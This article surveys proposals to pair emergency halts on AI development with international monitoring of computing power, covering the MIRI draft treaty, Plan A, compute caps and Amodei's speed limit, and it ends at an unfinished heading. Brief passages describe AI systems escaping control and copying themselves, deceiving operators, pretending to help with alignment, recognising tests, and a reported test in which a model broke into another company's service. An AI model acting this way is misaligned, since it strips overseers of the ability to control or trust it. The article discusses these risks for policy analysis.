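# Emergency halts on AI development paired with global monitoring of computing power

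## What these plans propose and why they centre on computing power

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) pair an emergency halt with international monitoring of computing power. Governments would declare an emergency and order AI developers to stop specified work, usually training new models above a certain size. They would also monitor the specialised chips that AI needs, tracking where they are, who holds them and what jobs they run. Most of these plans stem from a fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. No government has adopted such a plan.

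Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, described the pairing in its plainest form. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. They designed their plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", for a world in which leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the acute emergency, then set up a worldwide regime to monitor computing power ("compute") and strictly limit how much anyone may use for training.

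The halt and the monitoring depend on each other. A country that halts and cannot check on its rivals has only their word that they have halted too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the same institute, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a formal model and reaches a somewhat more favourable result, in which a paused leader stays in front for longer than its raw lead suggests. This is because a follower advances partly by picking up what the leader has done, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. The lead still shrinks, because the follower also advances through its own research. In the same model, two rivals can sustain a joint pause only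 if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating.

Monitoring fails without a halt order because inspectors might see a dangerous training run begin but have no power to end it, or even a rule that it violated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares this to taxation, where audits are no use without a tax code to check against, and a lack of audits invites evasion.

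An order to halt AI development can go out in a day, but chip tracking and inspection take far longer to build. Barnett and colleagues judged that most of the halt plans they reviewed relied on techniques still at a low level of readiness. Much of the dispute over these plans comes from the gap between how soon a halt can be ordered and how soon it can be monitored.

### How developers make a frontier model

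A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Developers make it from data, algorithms (methods written as code) and compute (computing power). During training, thousands of chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to make its predictions slightly better. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. The developer's spending produces these weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run the model.

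Running a trained model, called inference, takes little compute per answer but a lot in total. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Over that year, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent most of its research compute on experiments rather than on training finished models. A rule against large training runs would therefore still allow a large number of chips to be used for other work.

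Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, contains the usual way of working this out from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Take 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, and run them at 40% for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

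10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some sixteen times as much as the 90-day run. A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer, but the 90-day run would take 154 years on 16 H100s. Planners therefore target large clusters of chips and mostly leave small ones alone.

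A compute threshold is a figure in FLOP above which developers must report a run, get approval for it or not start it at all. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a different quantity: the speed of a machine in operations per second. Some proposals set limits on both.)

### Why compute is the point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the case on which most later plans rest. Compute matters because models have so far become more capable as developers used more of it on them. Developers have therefore kept using more, and Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Compute is also physical, unlike everything else that goes into a model.

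A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The industrial building that houses it can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a power connection, so it is hard to overlook. Whoever holds the chips can deny others access, and a chip running one user's job is unavailable to other users. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. They can also start with production, since a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

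Ideas have none of these properties. Once a researcher publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Model weights are just as easy to copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary portable drive. Training also creates copies, because developers hold the weights on many chips at once and save checkpoints as they go. A developer who deleted a dangerous model in good faith could not prove it. And while a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. Barnett concludes that governments should act before a dangerous model exists,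 while building one still requires a large facility that is easy to spot. For training at today's scale, I see no good answer to this argument in the literature, and even critics of a halt tend to object on other grounds.

That last remark goes beyond the evidence here, since the works cited so far are mostly by people who favour controls on compute, and critics may well dispute it.

Algorithmic progress weakens the case for centring these plans on computing power, because better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability. The estimates Barnett collects range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction each year. A model that now takes 10,000 chips would take 16 in about six years at the low rate, or in about a year and a half at the high rate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also notes that a compute cap alone does not pause progress, because data and algorithms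 keep improving. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well as training.

Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, and an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They do not argue for a halt or any other specific policy. They disagree among themselves about which controls are desirable, and warn that careless ones could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. People who propose a halt draw on their work to claim that governments can control compute, but have to argue separately that governments should use that control to stop development.

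### From the open letter to the current designs

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, brought the idea of a pause to a wide public. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

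The letter contains both halves of the later plans, a pause and the monitoring of computing power, but does not connect them. It lists tracking of "large pools of computational capability" among reforms for policymakers to pursue in parallel, and it gives no method for verifying the pause. Its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", is not a quantity that an inspector could measure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and the laboratories did not pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause*, a brief of 12 April 2023, went further than the letter and recommended regulating organisations' access to computational power.

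*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, November 2023) combines emergency halts and compute monitoring in one legal text. States would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. They would review the moratorium figure at least once a year, since algorithmic progress would make it too generous. Article IV would commit each state to create and regularly test emergency plans for quickly detecting and halting dangerous development, for instance by stopping a training run before or just after it crosses the threshold. Under Article V, states would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips and accept checks that could also uncover secret sites.

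The draft gives little detail on how anyone would carry out the checks; states only agree to negotiate a protocol for independent investigators. It is also harsher than its title suggests, because Miotti's ban covers possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them. Several models already on the market in late 2023 exceeded 10^24 FLOP, including GPT-4 by outside estimates, so the treaty, read literally, would have taken them out of service.

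Later proposals gave more detail on how such plans would work. Al Ramiah and colleagues combined chip registries, licences and limits built into hardware in what they call a "Compute Pause Button", and Scher and colleagues drafted a full agreement around a coalition led by the United States and China.

### What a halt leaves alone

In most of the newer designs, a halt stops developers from making more capable models but lets them keep running existing ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines this kind of agreement, under which companies would give up frontier research but could still serve existing models to customers.

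A slowdown, which its advocates also call pacing, reduces the speed of AI development without stopping it. This is a much smaller political request than a halt, but Barnett argues that it needs largely the same infrastructure, because a government has to see training to slow it, and a country that slows down alone risks falling behind. The argument holds for governments that want high assurance. Governments content to rely on legal liability, or on companies' own safety reports, could manage with much less monitoring.

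A company banned from releasing a model could still use it internally, including for research on its successor, and a thief could still take the weights. Monitoring internal use means monitoring inference, which is harder to police than training because it needs far fewer chips.

Barnett and colleagues discuss shutting down a single running system in a separate appendix. Their examples are a data centre running an AI that has escaped its operators' control, and one running an AI that criminals are using for a large cyberattack. If the system is confined to data centres, switching it off is fairly simple. If copies have spread to personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could switch it off, and the options they list for further study include cutting parts of the electrical grid. A government facing a real emergency might have to order both a shutdown and a halt on training, because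 a shutdown doesn't stop other developers from training new models and a halt doesn't stop copies that are already running.

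## Deciding what to stop

An order to halt AI development has to specify which activities must stop. Plans range from governments banning large-scale training and much AI research, possibly for decades, to a developer waiting a few weeks before using a new model to help build the next one. They differ mainly in how much further they would let AI improve and how much people would lose by waiting.

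### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 has the widest scope. Scher and colleagues meant it to last until someone can build superintelligence safely, so it would restrict both computing power and research, the two things that make models better.

States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. The developer would first have to give the treaty's technical body access to its code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China at the data centre would each have to agree in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval.

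Developers often improve a finished model with further training, called post-training. The treaty would set a separate cap on this, 10^23 FLOP, for any model that predates it. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed the Strict Threshold by mid-2025. Governments could not stop people from running the many that have public weights, but could still prevent large modifications. Unlike Miotti's 2023 treaty, this one would let companies keep selling access to their existing models.

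Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. States would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. Owners would keep their chips, and big data centres would stay in place, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

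The limits on research cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of faster or more efficient AI chips. Scientists could still use AI in drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and other specific applications. The technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars, and let them exceed even the Strict Threshold under its oversight.

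An executive council would govern all this, at first with only two members, the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would endanger security, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues wanted few members so that the council could adapt quickly, and they chose these two because no agreement would work without both. The vetoes would make it hard for one government to loosen the rules under commercial pressure, but they would also let either government block a tightening that the other thought urgent.

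### What the thresholds would catch

The 16-chip limit and the training thresholds fit together, as a short calculation shows. An H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second if it works with 8-bit numbers and achieves half its peak speed, which Scher and colleagues consider optimistic but realistic. Sixteen of them perform 1.6 × 10^16 a second, so:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days

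10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 62,500,000 seconds, or about 2 years

The owner of the largest legal unmonitored cluster could therefore train a model in the monitored range within a week, but would need two years to train a forbidden one. Those times rise to 18 days and five years if the cluster uses 16-bit numbers and runs at 40% of peak speed, as assumed for the 90-day training run described earlier. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would break the rule by accident.

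The Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP is low. About 130 H100s could reach it in 90 days, and at the 2025 price they would cost roughly $4 million, which a modest start-up could afford. Two models that exceeded it were not the most capable of their day. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used 500 times as much compute as the treaty would allow.

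Scher and colleagues set the figure low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because algorithms will probably have improved by the time a treaty takes effect. They would rather limit a model's abilities than the compute used to train it, but no one can reliably predict those abilities before training. They also point out that earlier arms treaties have set limits below existing levels. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

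The naval comparison works only in part, because AI companies would keep their existing models, the equivalent of the warships. For some time, the best models in use would be ones from before the treaty, more capable than anything a developer could legally train afterwards. These models would gradually become outdated, because a company could update them with up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training but could not train a full-scale replacement on newer data.

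### A slower route to the same agreement

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty. In an appendix they sketch how the United States and China might work up to it in five stages, and they describe this as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

The two heads of state would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries would start tracking chips at home and researching verification methods. In the second stage they would set up secure lines between senior officials, confidentially brief each other each year on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and give notice of major training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test ways to check how chips are used. The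 treaty would take effect in the fourth stage, and in the fifth the world would work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.

The staged route halts AI development only at the fourth stage, whereas Barnett and colleagues' "Last-minute Wake-up" starts with the halt. The staged route leads to a better-monitored halt if AI advances slowly enough to leave time for three rounds of diplomacy. Governments have made a small start. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), welcomed White House steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China.

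### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a temporary halt on training above a compute threshold, without MIRI's restrictions on research. They do not settle on a threshold, but they cite two examples from regulatory proposals: 10^25 FLOP for a training run, which is ten times MIRI's limit, and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose enforcing the halt in three ways, and say the system would probably collapse if any one were missing. Manufacturers would build restrictions into the hardware, such as a cap on total operations, a licence the chip needs to keep working, or a design that lets chips connect only in fixed groups. Officials would trace chips from the factory to the user. Governments would use export controls and production quotas to limit how many chips exist and who can buy them. The researchers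 acknowledge that some of these tools, especially the hardware ones, are not ready to deploy.

They decided against using tests of dangerous capabilities as the threshold, because a test can find only the dangers its designers thought of, and an advanced model may fail in ways that nobody foresaw. They would use tests only to check whether a model had matched an earlier level of general performance with less compute. Whenever one had, a panel of experts would lower the compute threshold to compensate.

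The plan is much less intrusive than MIRI's because it leaves research unrestricted, but it would become more intrusive over time. Because research would continue, the panel would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the halt would cover ever smaller training runs by ever smaller organisations. The production quotas would also affect people who only use existing models, because a chip shortage would probably raise the price of using them.

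### Plan A: stop, then resume under supervision

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published "AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year scenario in which the American government makes good decisions and other countries behave as they realistically might. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence for good but can slow its arrival until the world is ready.

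In Plan A, the two countries first declare their chips and suspend all new training, for about six months in the scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, both governments then move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. In the early 2030s, companies resume training there under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. The companies can sell the resulting models, and people everywhere can use them.

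In the mid-2030s, development stops again once models are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Operators keep these models in heavily guarded data centres, where other AI systems and people monitor them. They set huge numbers of the models to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. No one goes on to build superintelligence until researchers are very confident they have a solution.

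MIRI would not let AI advance nearly so far before solving alignment. The blogger gives several reasons for not waiting. Arms-control deals tend to break down. The American-Russian START treaties lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project assumes that a cheating country could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and calculates that a secret project with that many chips would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving, and the world stays exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that AI might help to reduce.

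Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can do the alignment research. Early human-level systems may not be good enough at it, and systems that are good enough may already be dangerous and might only pretend to help. The Plan A team answers that guards and monitors could extract useful work from an untrustworthy human-level AI, though not from a superintelligence. The choice between the two plans depends largely on this point and on how long one expects a deal between Washington and Beijing to hold. Neither side has strong evidence. Nobody has yet tried to keep such an AI under guard, and the historical treaties covered weapons, which companies did not make money from by selling access to the public.

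The plan's supporters do not present it as safe. Its authors see a 5 to 20% chance that governments will do something like it, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox on the Effective Altruism Forum. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments did so.

### Limiting the compute that goes into research

All the plans so far need other countries to cooperate. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, members of the same group, describe four options the United States could carry out alone. They call these options tentative.

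The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Lifland and colleagues think the government could do this today with almost no preparation, but they see it as a stopgap. A milder version would reserve, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Publication matters because safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, and a company gains little from secretly working on capabilities if its competitors can read the results.

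The third option would restrict which models a company may use to automate its own research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Under the fourth, outside assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government would set a limit, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth option ideal because a company could move faster whenever it found a safer way to do so. But they admit that risk estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them.

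They expect an American slowdown to slow China as well. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from, and less worth stealing.

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) developed part of this into a more specific proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. From January 2027, each company could use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research, which includes training better models, running experiments and generating training data. Independent auditors would check the companies' reports of their compute use. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. When it cuts capabilities research to about a fifth, the share for customers rises to 51%, and safety and other research also gets more.

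They roughly estimate that a 15% cap would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use this term for the point at which AI systems improve their successors so fast that progress becomes uncontrollable. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to arrange Plan A or the MIRI treaty. They also acknowledge that capabilities research is hard to define. Much safety work makes models more useful too, and they would count any such work against the cap. A company under a tight cap might then cut the safety research that also improves its products.

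### Amodei's speed limit and his case against a pause

Amodei wants to slow AI development but opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop.

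Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the pacing element would use capability thresholds to hold back models whose safety had not kept up. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the recommended wait as 60 to 90 days.

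The purpose of a halt is to slow a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. This is already happening. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with that help. If each model could start building its successor as soon as it was finished, progress might become too fast for people to supervise.

Anthropic has adopted a version of the rule with a wait of only 14 days, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei says the wait may grow. The Straits Times saw the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors to keep pace with rivals. Parekh relays Amodei's point that six weeks is a long time when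 the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress would accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, the speed limit alone provides about a third of a year, though a different model of progress could give a different figure, and Amodei does not rely on the speed limit alone. Lifland and colleagues' nine-month rule would put a larger gap between the newest AI system and the one used for research.

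Other critics think Amodei has picked the wrong goal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop because slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour does not help much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and therefore requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research immediately, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed.

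Amodei's first reason is a strong argument against one country halting alone. It is much weaker against a halt that China joins and the United States can verify, because neither country could then use the other's restraint to get ahead. The disagreement depends mostly on his third reason, which the essay does little to support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. MIRI lists many reasons to think alignment is difficult, but it cannot show that a careful developer would fail, either.

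### Benefits forgone and economic costs

Amodei's second reason, the benefits of AI, applies to every halt, however well governments enforce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the pace, a halt of even a few years would mean that many people die of diseases AI could have cured.

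Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean forgoing beneficial AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead, but they do not put figures on any of this. The likely costs would fall on different parts of the economy, and some are easier to judge than others.

Existing services should be disrupted least, since a ban on new training would free many chips for them. Customers might well get cheaper and faster service. The main exception is MIRI's rule that operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. If verification methods were still poor when the treaty took effect, that rule could interrupt services that many businesses depend on.

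Investors would lose more. They have paid for chips and data centres expecting much better models, and a long halt would remove that prospect but leave the debts. The United States might also have to compensate owners if it took over their chips. A 15% cap would cause smaller losses, because companies would still improve their models and would have more compute to sell to customers. A 60-day wait would cost a company little directly, unless a competitor ignored it.

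Some people would lose their jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and the treaty would ban much of what those people now do. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for helping them, an international centre established in 1994 that found peaceful employment for Soviet nuclear scientists.

The loss of benefits from future models is probably the largest downside of a halt and certainly the hardest to estimate. MIRI's exemptions for medicine and other specific uses would preserve some of these benefits. A specialised system for designing drugs could continue to improve, but Amodei's hopes rest on AI with broad intellectual ability, which the treaty is meant to stop from advancing. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifice, and that governments routinely accept burdensome precautions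 against much smaller risks. Their argument is persuasive if the risk is anywhere near that high and a halt would remove most of it, but people who think the risk is tiny or expect the treaty to fail will disagree.

Another reply is that existing AI would still bring large benefits after a halt. According to Rodriguez and Cox, AI at today's level would still change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. This seems plausible, because businesses usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. But these benefits would not help people with diseases that today's models cannot help to cure.

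The Plan A team makes the bolder claim that their slowdown would hardly feel like one. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers". In their scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and the Astral Codex Ten post predicts a cure for cancer by 2035. The team wrote the scenario to illustrate its recommendations, and these figures rest on the assumption that AI systems will be able to do nearly any intellectual job. Someone who doubts that assumption should expect much less growth from Plan A, but should also worry less about superintelligence and so see less reason for a slowdown.

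Even in that optimistic story, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend" paid from the proceeds of AI. A longer halt would give governments more time to prepare for mass unemployment, which Scher and colleagues count among its advantages.

Another objection is that a government that tracks chips, inspects data centres and monitors researchers could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues admit this but consider the present course worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. The objection is weaker against the speed limit and the compute cap, which apply to a handful of companies and leave ordinary researchers alone.

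The table lists the plans from widest to narrowest scope.

| Plan | What would stop | What could continue | Main cost | Duration or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training of older models above 10^23; research on better general AI and AI chips | Existing models; approved training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP; specialised applications | Benefits of more capable general AI; losses to investors | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |
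| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Training above a threshold that experts would lower over time | Smaller training runs; research on algorithms | Fewer chips; more training runs caught each year | Temporary, with no fixed length |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | All new training at first, then training above a rising capability ceiling | Existing models; supervised training after the first stop | Later arrival of superintelligence; mass unemployment | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |
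| US pause (Lifland and colleagues, first option) | All work by US companies on more capable frontier models | Serving customers | Loss of some of the US lead if it lasts | A stopgap until other rules are ready |
| Compute cap (Larsen and Dean) | Capabilities research beyond 15% of a company's compute | Serving customers; safety research; slower work on capabilities | Slower improvement of products | About one year |
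| Speed limit (Amodei) | Use of a new frontier model to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days | Training; safety work; research with older models | Small, if competitors comply | 126 days for a 60-day wait, by Gould and Bostock's estimate |

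## Defining the emergency and detecting it

The plans described so far specify what to stop more exactly than when to stop it. An emergency halt needs a trigger, an event or finding that puts it into effect, and somebody has to notice the trigger in time. A false alarm would deprive people of better AI for no reason and make officials slower to believe the next warning. A missed alarm could mean that the halt comes too late to work.

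### Four kinds of trigger

Governments could wait to call a halt until AI has done serious harm, as they do in Barnett and colleagues' "Last-minute Wake-up". They would then have to decide how much harm justifies a halt. One possible threshold comes from California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

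Investigators would then have to show that AI caused the harm, and the cause may not be obvious for weeks. If a cyberattack takes down a power grid, the attacker might be an AI acting alone, a criminal using an AI, or a criminal working without one. A false alarm would be a real disaster wrongly blamed on AI. Governments could also miss harm spread over thousands of small incidents, none of them large enough to count as an emergency.

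A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alarm governments but small enough to recover from. The evidence would be logs of what the model did, proof that nobody told it to, and some reason to expect worse from a stronger model. Officials would have to use their judgement, and early reports can mislead them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's service during a security test and made unauthorised changes. A contractor had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access, so this was not the escape it sounds like. The more common mistake is probably to miss a warning shot, because a developer fixes each incident as it comes and nobody asks what the incidents have in common.

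A dangerous capability or a failed safety test can signal an emergency before anyone is hurt. Evaluators might find that a model can copy itself to other computers, or that it deceives its operators. Al Ramiah and colleagues objected that such tests can miss unforeseen dangers. In an international halt, each country must also believe the other's results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the evaluators must have the right model, the process must be secure for both sides, and the tests must be effective. Secure hardware could help with the first two, though existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as still in its early stages.

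Even a good test gives many false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 models in 10,000 are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones:

dangerous models flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

safe models flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

share of alarms that are real: 90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

If a halt required a model to fail a second, independent test, 81 dangerous models and about 25 safe ones would fail both, and 77% of alarms would be real. But 19 dangerous models would be missed instead of 10. Tests are also less independent than this in practice, because a model that recognises one test and behaves well may recognise the other.

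Finally, governments could halt AI development because they will soon lose the ability to do so. Barnett makes this kind of argument in *The Closing Window*. The evidence would be trends in how fast algorithms improve, how many chips are untracked, and how much AI research AI does by itself, so governments could act even if no model had misbehaved.

The problem is that estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary so widely. Training that now takes 10,000 chips might fit on an unmonitored cluster of 16 in about six years at the slow rate, or in a year and a half at the fast rate. Suppose governments needed two years to find and register the world's chips. If algorithms improve at the slow rate, they could wait almost four years before starting, but at the fast rate they would already be about five months late. A false alarm would mean halting years too early, and if governments missed a real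 emergency, they could not correct the mistake. They would also find it hard to convince voters of an emergency by showing them a graph.

### Who would notice

Developers will usually know about an emergency first, because they hold the logs and have models that nobody outside has seen. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer covered.

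Fifteen days is too long for most emergencies. It is a sixth of a 90-day training run, and an AI that was copying itself could spread a long way in that time. Seventy-two hours would suit a warning shot that needs some investigation, but not an attack in progress. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), US and Chinese experts warned that an AI interfering with a nuclear command network could leave one government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it.

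Shorter deadlines would not fix everything, because the California clock starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and the legal definition is narrow. It mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at another company that injures nobody might not count. A bad test result on an unreleased model probably would not either, so the deadlines do little for a government that wants to act on a model's capabilities.

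Outside evaluators could fill part of that gap. Nolan describes a voluntary arrangement, agreed at the White House in August 2026, under which American officials can review a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The administration has not published it, but Nolan's sources said it leaves out models with public weights and does not clearly define "national-security risk". Companies were reportedly told to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. An official might therefore see a dangerous model only after its developer had been using it internally for months.

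Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and employee interviews to work well, because both have strong precedents and can check many kinds of claim, from how a company trains its models to how many chips a factory makes. But one employee may know only part of what is happening. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but an engineer on a secret military project would take a far greater personal risk by speaking out than one at a company.

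Intelligence services may be the only source of information about a hidden foreign project. They might learn that a rival had bought chips or started a large training run, but would find it much harder to learn whether the resulting model was dangerous. They also dislike revealing how they know things, which makes it hard to persuade a third country to join a halt based on their claims.

### Four cases from 2026

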